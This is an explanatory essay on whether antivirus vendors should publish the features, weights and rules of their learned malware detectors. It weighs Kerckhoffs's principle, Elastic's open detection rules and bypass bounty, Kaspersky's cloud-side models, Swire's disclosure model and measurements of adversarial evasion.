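# Should the features and weights of deployed malware detectors be published? Kerckhoffs's principle and adversarial evasion

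## What Kerckhoffs's principle says and how learned malware detectors work

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that the sender and receiver share and can easily replace. Computer security experts later adopted it as a general warning against security through obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of a system's design as its main protection.

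Many antivirus products now contain a learned malware detector, a classifier that the vendor trains on files already labelled malicious or benign and then uses to score unlabelled files. Whether Kerckhoffs's principle gives vendors a reason to publish how these classifiers work is open to dispute. One position is that vendors should publish the details, another is that they should withhold them, and a third is that they should withhold them but build each detector as though attackers already had them. The answer depends on what the principle requires and what a detector contains.

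### The rule of 1883 and its later forms

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for an army cipher in *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble ("qu'il n'exige pas le secret, et qu'il puisse sans inconvénient tomber entre les mains ...").

Kerckhoffs based this requirement on the practical needs of an army. A few people who exchange letters for a while can use almost any ingenious scheme, but army commanders need a method that will serve them all indefinitely. They cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and the enemy may capture whatever they carry. By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, its tables, codebooks and machines, and expressly not the key. An army has to give these materials to many people, and any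 engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise the whole system, even if nobody is a traitor. Kerckhoffs condemned the codebook that the French army was then using on that ground alone.

Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. If the enemy captures a key, the army only has to agree on another, whereas replacing a captured design means new tables or machines for everyone. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget this clause about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs did not think replacement was easy. Some officers were ready to tolerate a breakable cipher because they could always change keys, and he answered that this freedom, though essential, was a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through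 a long campaign. His first requirement is therefore that the cipher be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically, since an army can safely lose the design only if the design is strong.

Kerckhoffs also wrote that the war ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could pass on to anyone and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away. The modern definition is more limited. Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, that security must lie in the choice of keys only, and everything else "should be considered public knowledge". A designer can consider something public without publishing it, and much of the disagreement about detectors concerns the difference between the two.

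In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon condensed the rule to the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used." He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key. The sender turns a message M into a cryptogram E by the operation E = TᵢM, where i stands for the key. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender picked. He granted that this was pessimistic and thought it safe for that reason. He also thought it realistic in the long run, since designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. Secrecy then depends on the enemy not knowing which of several transformations the sender used. A system with a single key has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply its one inverse.

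Saltzer and Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under "open design", one of the paper's eight principles, protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance. Outside reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical customer can check it before relying on it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they acknowledged that some people, especially those used to military security, disagreed. These critics accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but would have kept the design secret anyway, because they thought secrecy made breaking in harder and, especially, increased the intruder's risk of detection.

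### One file, from bytes to verdict

Suppose someone downloads a Windows program and a detector examines it before it runs. A convenient example is the public research model that Joyce, Zak and colleagues released with a data set of 3.2 million files in *EMBER2024* (2025).

The first step is feature extraction, in which software measures a fixed list of the file's properties, called the feature set, without running the file. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, what the headers contain, whether the file has a digital signature, and any warnings a parser gives when reading it. The classifier receives only the resulting list of 2,568 numbers, not the file itself.

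Next comes the score. The EMBER2024 detector consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a short series of tests on individual features, and every path through the tests ends at a leaf that holds a number. The detector adds up one number from each tree and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = σ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x))

Here x is the list of features, each f is one tree, and σ is a standard function that maps any number into that range. In *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write almost any such model as h_θ(x), where θ stands for the parameters. These are the weights in a neural network, or the tests and leaf values in a tree model. Training adjusts θ until the scores fit the labels, in this case on 2.6 million files collected over 52 weeks. θ then stays fixed until the vendor trains the model again.

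Finally, the detector compares s(x) with a threshold, usually written τ. If s(x) is at least τ, the detector labels the file "malicious" and the product blocks it. Otherwise the file runs.

Newer designs replace the early stages of this pipeline and keep the final ones. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) converted analysis tools' findings about each program into a text summary. A language-based model read the summary and gave a probability for each of 32 questions about the program's behaviour. Decision trees then combined those answers with a second score derived from the model's internal representation of the text. This detector's features are therefore partly the output of another model with its own weights. The final score is still compared with a threshold, but files with scores in a middle band could also be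 set aside for human review.

### Why vendors set the threshold so high

Lowering the threshold τ raises both the detection rate, which is the share of malicious files that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags.

*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of about 80 harmless files to every malicious one on a typical network. At that ratio, a false-positive rate of 1% yields 0.8 false alarms for every malicious file, so about 44% of all alarms are false even if the detector misses nothing. At 0.1%, the share falls to about 7%. Each false alarm interrupts somebody's work, takes up support staff's time and damages the vendor's reputation. *Security: Doing Whatever is Needed... and Not a Thing More!* (2018) notes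 that false positives get much worse press than missed malware, which mostly concerns insiders. Production systems therefore aim for a rate of 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001%, as Nguyen and colleagues report. According to *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), people interviewed about scanning PyPI, the public repository of Python software, wanted a yes-or-no answer and a false-positive rate of effectively zero.

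As a result, detectors miss some malware. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much on SOREL-20M, a public collection of 20 million files from the security company Sophos. They averaged the scores of five neural networks and, separately, those of five tree models. They then chose thresholds on one part of the data and counted detections on another part containing 4.2 million files.

| Target false-positive rate | Malware caught by the neural networks | Malware caught by the tree models |
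|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 9.9% |

At the strictest setting, the better detector misses one malicious file in five, and the weaker one misses nine in ten. This doesn't show that trees perform poorly in general, since the EMBER2024 trees caught 94.48% of the malware in their own test files at a false-positive rate of 1%.

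Published detection rates at very low false-positive rates can be inaccurate because researchers have commonly chosen the threshold using the test files themselves, whereas a vendor has to fix it before seeing the files its detector will scan. Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing the threshold this way can make the reported detection rate wrong by more than 30% of its value. A threshold set in advance can also miss its target. The one they set for the tree models at 0.1% flagged 0.149% of the benign test files, and Basciano and colleagues' threshold for 1% flagged 1.45% while catching 93.47% of the malware. Basciano and colleagues also report a detection rate of 59.15% at 0.1%, but they took that figure from the test results, and with 14,534 benign files in the whole study, it rests on at most about fifteen false alarms. The steep fall in detection is believable, but the exact figure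 is too uncertain for a vendor to plan around.

### On the customer's machine and on the vendor's servers

A commercial product rarely consists of one model. Microsoft says its Defender Antivirus uses a set of lightweight models on the customer's device, which return a result within milliseconds, and more advanced protections on Microsoft's servers. If a threat is unknown to the device, the device sends the file, or only data about the file, to the servers. If the customer turns this service off, only the local models and similar functions remain.

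Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how these parts worked together in October 2017, when a user in St. Petersburg downloaded new ransomware disguised as a Flash update. The software on the user's machine flagged the file as suspicious and queried the cloud service. Several models there, using only data about the file, also rated it suspicious, but not with a high enough probability to reach the threshold for blocking it. The service then had the machine lock the file and upload it, and processed the file itself within seconds. The download went through at least three sets of checks.

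Where a detector's model runs matters a great deal to the question of publication. The vendor delivers an on-device model to every customer, and some customers may be attackers. A model on a server stays with the vendor, and outsiders see only its outputs.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Adversarial evasion means altering malware so that it still works but the detector scores it as benign. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on images, where the altered image only has to look the same to a person. Evasion happens after training. Corrupting the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

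Detectors miss some malware whose makers have probably never seen their weights, so a miss is not in itself a sign of evasion. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal had initially flagged. When they mixed these with the benign test files, their own detector scored 0.57 on a measure of precision and recall for which 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 when they instead used malware from families absent from its training data. Any estimate of the harm from publication has to take these existing misses as its baseline.

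Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, often the feature set, and a black-box attacker sees only its verdicts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines these terms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It calls black-box attacks the most practical because they require only ordinary use of the system, and says researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. It adds that knowledge of the feature representation is an important assumption in cybersecurity, where features are extracted before they reach the model.

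Definitions of white-box and grey-box attacks vary, though. NIST at one point counts the training data as part of white-box knowledge, so an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data is in the grey-box class. However, its section on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. Papernot and colleagues had earlier used "white box" for an attacker with only some information about the model or its data. Attackers in two experiments with the same label may therefore have had quite different information, so it is safer to check what each attacker had.

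### What a vendor could publish

"Publishing the detector" could mean releasing any of six things. EMBER2024, for example, released some in full and others in part.

| Item | What it is | What Joyce and colleagues released |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set | The properties the detector measures | The full list, with the code that extracts it |
| Architecture | The type and size of the model | The type of tree model and its training settings |
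| Weights | The numbers fixed in training | 14 trained classifiers |
| Threshold | The score at which the verdict changes | No single value, but a curve of detection against false positives |
| Training data | The labelled files | Labels, feature vectors and file fingerprints, but not the files |
| Hand-written rules | Signatures and other tests that analysts write | None: the benchmark has only classifiers |

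EMBER2024 shows that these items can be published separately, but because it is a benchmark that protects no customers, it is little evidence of what a vendor would lose by publishing them. The last row matters more in products than in research, because commercial antivirus software combines learned models with signatures, which match known threats, and with other rules of thumb. ClamAV, a free and open-source engine, illustrates how much detection can depend on signatures. According to *Security*, the signature supplier SaneSecurity claimed in 2016 that ClamAV detected 97.11% of threats with SaneSecurity's database of about 4,000 signatures and 13.82% with the nearly 250,000 signatures that came with the engine. SaneSecurity was advertising its own product, but the engine was the same and public in both cases.

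A vendor that released only its feature set would turn a black-box attacker into a grey-box one. If it also released the architecture and weights, the attacker would have white-box knowledge of the classifier, but the vendor could still keep the rules and the models on the server private. People who argue for or against publication are not always talking about the same items.

Kerckhoffs could easily separate the system from the key. The system was the tables, codebooks and machines, and the key was something small that two officers could remember and replace. No part of a detector so clearly fits the description of a key. Many products keep their weights secret, and each retraining changes them, but weights are large and expensive to replace, and whether they can count as a key is contested. It is therefore unclear which of the six items is "the system" and which, if any, is "the key".

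## The case for publishing detectors

The vendors who argue for publication point to how cryptographers work and to how much attackers can find out anyway. They do not try to identify which part of a detector corresponds to a cryptographic key.

In *No More Secret Sauce!*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Joshua Saxe (2021) argued that machine learning had made dramatic progress in language, vision and robotics, but that misleading marketing and unverifiable claims were holding it back in security. Saxe, then chief scientist at the security company Sophos, wanted vendors to publish their models so that others could criticise them openly, as cryptographers do with ciphers. Under this proposal, vendors would also compare their models on shared benchmarks and stop quoting accuracy figures that outsiders cannot reproduce.

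Sophos had said much the same in December 2020, when it released a group of data sets, tools and methods. Joe Levy, its chief technology officer, said that claims about AI were so opaque that buyers could not tell which were true, and that buyers' scepticism would slow progress. He thought standards or regulation would take too long to fix this, so vendors would have to change their own habits.

The complaint about accuracy figures has some support. If a vendor calculates a detection rate on private files, a customer cannot find the mistake in choosing thresholds that Nguyen and colleagues described. But Nguyen and colleagues needed only public data and research models to find it, so their result is more direct support for sharing data than for publishing a vendor's detector. Independent laboratories also give buyers detection rates for closed products, though not an explanation of why those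 products miss some malware.

Saxe did not specify in the talk's abstract whether "models" meant only their architecture or also the trained weights. The difference matters because a vendor that published only the architecture would withhold most of what determines its detector's verdicts, whereas cryptographers publish everything about a cipher except the key.

### What public attack contributed to AES

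The best-known example of openness in cryptography is the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher now used across the internet. AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, which had a public algorithm, but the US government and IBM kept some of the reasons for its design secret, and for years people suspected a hidden weakness. In 1997 NIST invited anyone to propose a replacement. Entrants had to publish a full specification and their own analysis of possible attacks. NIST accepted fifteen designs in 1998 and asked the world's cryptographers to break them. Many of those cryptographers had entered designs of their own, so they had good reason to look for flaws in the others.

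Public review quickly exposed weak candidates. Cryptographers found a flaw in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the same conference where its designers presented it, and others published attacks on LOKI97 and FROG. NIST named five finalists in 1999. Nobody broke the full version of any finalist, so cryptographers attacked weakened versions. Rijndael, the eventual winner, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. The best attacks at the time of the decision reached six or seven rounds, and the remaining rounds gave a rough measure of the safety margin. NIST considered all five finalists secure enough and chose Rijndael in 2000 largely because it ran well on many kinds of hardware, so public attacks had done more to eliminate weak designs than to decide among the finalists.

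None of this put anyone's data at risk, because nobody yet relied on the candidates. A vendor that publishes a detector its customers already rely on invites attacks on it, and has to repair each weakness before criminals use it. The design of AES has also stayed the same since NIST made it a standard in 2001, so every failed attack adds to people's confidence in it. Vendors keep retraining their detectors, so a result about last year's weights may not hold for this year's. Criticism of a feature set would probably last longer, since the feature list in EMBER, the series of public research data sets that led to EMBER2024, changed only twice between 2018 and 2025.

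The precedent therefore fits a research model better than a product. A research model stays fixed and isn't used to protect anyone, so outsiders can attack it for years without putting customers at risk. But unlike the design chosen in the AES competition, it doesn't go into use after it has been attacked.

### Elastic's argument that attackers already know

The software company Elastic applied the idea to a commercial product in August 2022, when it started publishing the rules and signatures in its endpoint software, which runs on each computer it protects. According to Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security*, this was the entire set then blocking threats. Some of the rules describe suspicious behaviour by running programs. Others are signatures in YARA, a widely used language for describing patterns in files and memory.

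Elastic's main reason for publishing its rules was that customers can check whether security software reduces their risk only if the vendor explains how it protects them. A customer who can read the rules can see where the product is strong and work on the gaps that matter most. Vendors of monitoring software, which collects and searches records from across an organisation, were already starting to share their detection logic, but endpoint vendors were not. Elastic called itself the first mover and hoped others would follow.

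Elastic also answered the objection that publication would help attackers get past the product. It argued that attackers would get the logic anyway, either by extracting it from the installed software or by trial and error. Elastic's shipped detection files were decoded in 2021, a year before the release, which supports the claim about extraction. Elastic concluded that a vendor should build protections that still work when attackers know them. It said it did this by targeting techniques that attackers find hard to avoid and by layering its protections, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. Elastic was also willing to let rivals benefit if they copied the rules.

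Publishing detection rules does little harm if attackers already have them, but that alone is no reason to publish. Elastic was writing about motivated attackers, and a public repository also helps those who would never have bothered to extract the rules. The argument about extraction applies only to what a vendor installs on customers' computers, and many products keep their larger models on the vendor's own servers. A vendor can also design and test its protections on the assumption that attackers know everything about them, without publishing anything.

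Elastic's *Why the best kind of cybersecurity is Open Security* argues more broadly that closed security software is itself a tempting target, because a single undetected attack on it can expose thousands of customers who had no way to audit it. Elastic says open development would bring in help from everyone with an interest in security. It also claims, without giving figures, that people who want to protect systems far outnumber those who want to exploit them. Even if that is true, it may not matter much, since most defenders will never read the rules and one attacker who finds a gap can use it against many customers.

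Elastic later published its ransomware detection logic too. This code scores each program's changes to files and stops the program if the score passes a threshold. Elastic wrote in *Ransomware protection in the open* that it hoped publication would bring more honest feedback, better detection and news of any critical flaws. The code is in a separate file, so Elastic can replace it without updating the rest of the product. Kerckhoffs wanted armies to be able to replace a key that easily, but the part Elastic can replace is a public piece of the design.

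### What vendors and researchers have released

Saxe asked for models, and Elastic published rules. The other large releases consist of research data, with models that their makers trained for comparison.

| Release | What anyone can obtain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER (2018) | Features and fingerprints of 1.1 million Windows files, labels for most of them, code and a benchmark model | The files, and the production model of Endgame, the company that made EMBER |
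| SOREL-20M (2020) | Features and labels for 20 million Windows files, 10 million disarmed malware samples and baseline models | The benign files and Sophos's production models |
| Elastic's repository (from 2022) | Behaviour rules, YARA rules and ransomware logic | Weights of any malware classifier, as of September 2024 |
| EMBER2024 (2025) | Features and labels for 3.2 million files in six formats, 14 benchmark models and the code that built the data set | The files |

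Endgame, a security company that joined Elastic in 2019, released its EMBER research model but not MalwareScore, the model in its own product. *Introducing Ember* advises readers not to use the EMBER model as an antivirus engine. Endgame had trained it with default settings, did not keep it up to date with new data, and said it performed worse than most production systems. But Endgame did offer it as a target for research on how attackers might use machine learning to get past antivirus engines, much as cryptographers publish a candidate cipher for others to attack.

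Elastic's repository has a similar gap. Ecosyste.ms' *Elastic Security detection content for Endpoint*, a copy of the repository's front page from September 2024, lists the three kinds of content in the table and no classifier weights. Elastic may have added other content since. Outsiders could report problems and make suggestions but could not edit the rules directly, because software generates the repository.

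None of these four releases is known to include the weights of a learned detector that was protecting customers at the time, though another vendor may have published such weights. The four releases therefore can't show what happens when a vendor publishes its product's weights, and Elastic's experience with rules may be a poor guide. A customer can read a rule and see what it detects, but would learn very little from reading the numbers in 500 decision trees and would have to run the model on many files to find where it fails.

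### What the research benchmarks led to

Other researchers have used the EMBER data to measure how quickly detectors get worse as malware changes, to study attacks and defences, and to teach students. By September 2025 they had cited the original paper more than 700 times, according to CrowdStrike, a security company that employs one of Joyce and colleagues.

It is harder to tell whether products improved. CrowdStrike credits EMBER with significant advances in commercial malware detection, including in its own Falcon platform, but it gives no figures, and its employee who worked on EMBER2024 had also helped create EMBER. Supporting the claim would require tracing a technique from EMBER research into a product and comparing the malware the product missed before and after adopting it. Vendors hold most of the data for that comparison. Although CrowdStrike praises openness, it also lists the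 need to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers among the obstacles to releasing security data.

In one clear case, public use of EMBER did expose a weakness, although the weakness was in the benchmark. The first EMBER model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9991 on the test files, which means it would score a random malicious file above a random benign one about 999 times in 1,000. Later researchers therefore had almost no room to show that their methods were better. The figure was also a poor guide to performance in a product, because a model can rank files almost perfectly and still miss a lot of malware at the false-positive rates that vendors need.

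In response, the second edition of EMBER used files from 2018 that were chosen to be harder to classify. About seven years after the first release, EMBER2024 added a separate test on malware that antivirus products had at first missed. Elastic, which had inherited the original EMBER repository from Endgame, closed it to further changes in April 2026.

A benchmark can also help products indirectly, by training the people who build them or by letting vendors reject a bad idea with little effort. These effects are plausible, though they wouldn't show up in citation counts. Publishing research models would also produce them, without requiring vendors to reveal anything about the detectors they sell.

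### What openness has brought Elastic

Elastic's rules are a better test because they protect paying customers. Other defenders also use them. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch runs Elastic's public YARA rules over files, and its *YARA Rule Repository* lists 3,144 rules and just over 8 million matches. But a match may be a false alarm, and the total doesn't show whether Elastic's own customers are safer than they would be with secret rules.

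Attackers also read the rules. Elastic Security Labs' *2025 State of Detection Engineering at Elastic* (2025) acknowledges that adversaries "often exploit the openness of our detection logic". Some had tried to use the exceptions that Elastic writes into its rules to prevent false alarms. Elastic has no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since it goes against the company's own case for openness. But it did not say how many of these attempts there were or how many succeeded, so the size of the harm is unknown.

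Elastic kept the rules public and planned to make them harder to evade. It also planned to copy the most important ones into its monitoring software, with broader conditions and fewer exceptions. The copies will probably raise more false alarms, but these do less harm in monitoring software, which alerts an analyst, than on a user's computer, where a false alarm can shut down a legitimate program. Elastic publishes its monitoring rules too, so its remedy for attackers' knowledge is a stricter set of public rules that takes up more of analysts' time.

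Elastic's measurements do not show whether publishing its rules raised or lowered its detection rate. Elastic Security Labs runs more than 500 samples a day through its protections, aims to catch at least 99% of the malicious ones and investigates those it misses. Its published results run from October 2023 to October 2024, when the rules had already been public for more than a year. Measuring the effect of publication would require earlier figures, or figures for a similar product with secret rules.

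Elastic has also tried to organise the kind of public attack that AES received. In January 2025 it announced that it would pay outsiders who found ways round its detection rules. It had paid more than $600,000 since 2017 for reports of flaws in its software, but had never offered a bounty on the rules. The first round ran until 1 September 2025 and covered only rules about behaviour on Windows. A submission that got past one rule but set off another did not count as a full bypass, which fits Elastic's argument that the layers matter more than any single rule. Even an attack that raised no alerts received only a medium rating, because Elastic had not defined the two higher tiers.

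The bounty's terms excluded bypasses that depend on the rules' exceptions, presumably because Elastic did not want to pay people for pointing out what anyone can read in its repository. Three months later, Elastic Security Labs described attackers exploiting such exceptions. The bounty left out the weakness that publication had most clearly exposed, so even a complete set of results would understate what attackers gain from reading the rules.

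Elastic does not appear to have published any results from the rule bounty. It would be useful to know how many bypasses researchers found, how long Elastic took to fix them, and how many of them criminals were already using. Only one dispute over a claimed bypass seems to have become public. In August 2025, Elastic (2025) replied to a researcher who said they had got past its behaviour rules and could run code remotely. Elastic said it could not reproduce either result and that the researcher had declined to share a working demonstration. The researcher later sent more material, which Elastic said did not change its assessment, and the company asked a neutral third party to review the finding. A disputed claim like this is weak evidence for or against the rules.

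Public scrutiny now takes more work to handle. Elastic's bounty programme, which covers all its products, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* attributes the increase to language models, which let people write reports with almost no effort. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report, so the six months' reports would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, mostly spent on reports that Elastic closes without finding a valid flaw. Elastic now uses an AI system that assesses a report for about $2 and matches its engineers' assessments 85% of the time, although a person still makes the final decision. The cryptographers who attacked the AES candidates were specialists who published under their own names, but a vendor that invites the public to attack its detector today has to find the few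 useful reports among many worthless ones.

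## The case for keeping detectors closed

Vendors can defend secrecy as a way to delay attackers, without claiming that it makes a detector secure. Detectors miss some malware even when nobody is trying to fool them, and an attacker who has the weights can find out privately which files the model misses. Without the weights, finding those files takes longer, and meanwhile the vendor may retrain the model, obtain a sample of the malware or improve another layer of the product.

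Kerckhoffs thought it was safe for an enemy to learn a cipher's design only if the cipher was unbreakable in practice. Unlike AES, learned detectors do not meet that condition, so a vendor can accept Kerckhoffs's reasoning and still decline to publish its detector.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, made a theoretical argument for secrecy. Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Modern cryptographers assume limited computing power, but still assume the attacker will find any practical way to break a system. Pavlovic asked why they limit attackers' computing power but not their ingenuity. If real attackers need time to understand a system, a defender gains by making the system harder to understand and by studying the attackers in the meantime. Pavlovic did not show how large this gain is, and it may be shrinking. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure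 of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that AI tools have made finding flaws much more efficient and have opened the work to more people.

### Kaspersky's advice to vendors

In *AI under Attack*, a 2019 white paper for the security company Kaspersky, Chistyakov and Andreev warn that an attacker who has a model inside an installed product can study it privately for as long as necessary. They cite Cylance, an antivirus product that outside researchers bypassed in July 2019 after analysing its code.

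Chistyakov and Andreev describe a conference at which a well-known vendor announced that it published all its machine-learning models on GitHub. When someone asked about attackers, the speaker replied that the average hacker lacked the skill to exploit the models. Chistyakov and Andreev call this "a very bold answer", because researchers were presenting work on attacking such models next door. Unskilled hackers can also use a tool written by one skilled person. Chistyakov and Andreev do not name the vendor, so outsiders can't check whether its products used the published models or whether publishing them lowered its detection rate.

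Chistyakov and Andreev's main recommendation is to keep the model on the vendor's servers. In Kaspersky's Android product, software on the phone collects the features of a new app and sends them to a large model in the cloud, which returns a decision. An attacker can still submit one altered app after another, but Chistyakov and Andreev say that this takes a lot of time and that Kaspersky would easily detect it.

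A vendor can also keep the model in its laboratory and use it to produce narrow detection records. One of Kaspersky's models finds what a group of similar malicious files have in common, and the company sends its customers a record containing a compact fingerprint of the group. The product on each computer calculates the same kind of fingerprint for every file it examines and looks for a match. An attacker who works out one record can evade only that record, and the laboratory model then generates a new one for the modified malware.

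Both arrangements leave gaps. A device without a connection cannot consult the cloud, and Kaspersky cannot make a new record until it has a copy of the modified malware. The white paper gives no figures on how often Kaspersky notices repeated attempts to fool its cloud models. It also does not measure how much knowing a model's details helps an attacker, although Kaspersky later tested this on a model of the type it uses. Kaspersky also had a commercial reason to recommend cloud protection, which it sells.

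Even Kaspersky does not rely on secrecy everywhere. Chistyakov and Andreev describe a model that scores how malicious a program's behaviour is. They consider it suitable for customers' own computers because adding harmless activity to a program can never lower its score.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to explain why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, which argues that disclosure can help attackers by pointing out weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, and can help defenders by teaching them how to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Swire named four cases according to the size of each effect.

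| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001, an earlier draft) uses a pit covered with leaves as its main example of a hidden defence. The pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk round it if they have seen it or heard about it. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they tell each other. Swire thought secrecy did little for mass-market software, which attackers can probe easily and repeatedly. Malware detectors are partly mass-market software, but they fit this description better on some points than on others.

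Anyone who buys a product with an on-device model can test files on it as often as they like. Swire noted that a hacker with many copies of a program will not mind if a hidden trap disables a few. If the model runs on a server, the vendor receives every query and can limit the number or investigate unusual patterns, so attackers get fewer attempts.

A verdict of "malicious" or "benign" reveals much less than the weights, which let an attacker calculate any file's score and see what contributed to it. But a product that blocks a file has to reveal its verdict. Swire contrasted a hidden pit, which is discovered when somebody falls in, with a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without noticing it. He thought that secrecy remained useful for surveillance even against repeated attacks. Blocking a file is like the pit, while monitoring software that silently alerts an analyst is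 more like the camera, so a vendor has a better reason to hide its monitoring rules than its blocking rules.

Vendors may also misjudge how much attackers learn. The security specialist Adam Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. In reply, Swire agreed that how much attackers learn was often hard to estimate.

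Attackers can share a discovery instantly and with almost no effort, which was one of Swire's main reasons for thinking that secrecy works less well on networks than on battlefields. But the security experts he interviewed said that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed someone else's script and could not fix it when a step failed. This supports keeping detectors closed, because publishing the weights would give everyone at once what a few skilled attackers might have kept to themselves.

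Some evidence for this comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure and found that full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks. The effect could be smaller for detectors, because attackers can use an announced flaw directly but would have to analyse a published model to find one.

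Swire also suggested that defenders could keep changing their hidden defenses, so that every attack is more like a first attack. Retraining a detector may have a similar effect, but only if the new model does not share the old one's weaknesses. A vendor would lose this advantage by publishing each new model on release, but might keep most of it by publishing only models it had already replaced.

Swire writes in a draft that once defenders have patched every hole they can, disclosing a remaining flaw only informs attackers. Flaws in a malware detector can be harder to fix than ordinary bugs, which a programmer can often fix by changing a few lines of code. When an outsider reports a missed file, the vendor can quickly add a signature for it, but retraining the model to catch similar files takes longer and may cause more false alarms.

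*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which is about general-purpose AI models, reports Shevlane and Dafoe's tentative conclusion that publication will tend to favour attackers as AI models become more capable and complex. It adds that researching a fix for some weaknesses takes a lot of time and money. The paper is mainly about the risk of people misusing a published model, which isn't a problem with malware detectors, but the point about slow repairs applies to them too.

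Secrecy can slow repairs too. In 2004 the security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's comparison with physical security, because victims of computer attacks may never discover them. A detector raises no alarm when it misses a malicious file, so a criminal who finds a gap in a closed detector may use it for a long time before the vendor notices. Publishing the detector would let honest researchers look for the same gap.

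Swire's conditions favour secrecy most for a model on a server, because publishing its weights would tell attackers much that they could not easily learn from its verdicts. The case for secrecy is weaker for an on-device model, which attackers already have in some form, though extracting it may take some effort. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises work on terrorism by Shapiro and Siegel that depends on similar considerations: how likely attackers are to have the information already, and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

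### What an attacker gains from one fact

Swire's model contains no measurements. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the effect of revealing only whether a model had any defence against altered inputs. They used image classifiers, not malware detectors. The attacker could not see or query the target model, so they prepared altered images on a substitute model in the hope that these would also fool the target.

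Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some for the CIFAR-10 data set and others for ImageNet. Attackers generally did better when their substitute matched the target. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified 77.4% of the altered images when the substitute was also undefended, but 26.8% when it was a defended model of medium strength. Defended targets misclassified 14.8% with an undefended substitute and 21.3% with the defended one. Without an attack, the error rates were 6.0% for undefended models and 12.3% for defended ones.

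An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which kind of model the defender uses. To measure the benefit, Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In the Nash game, attacker and defender choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice. The target's error rates for one of the attacks on ImageNet were as follows.

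| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended substitute** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended substitute** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender openly uses a defended model, the attacker picks a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Suppose the defender does so with probability q. The best q makes both substitutes equally good for the attacker:

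58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives a q of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so revealing the choice raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Transparency raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, transparency made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

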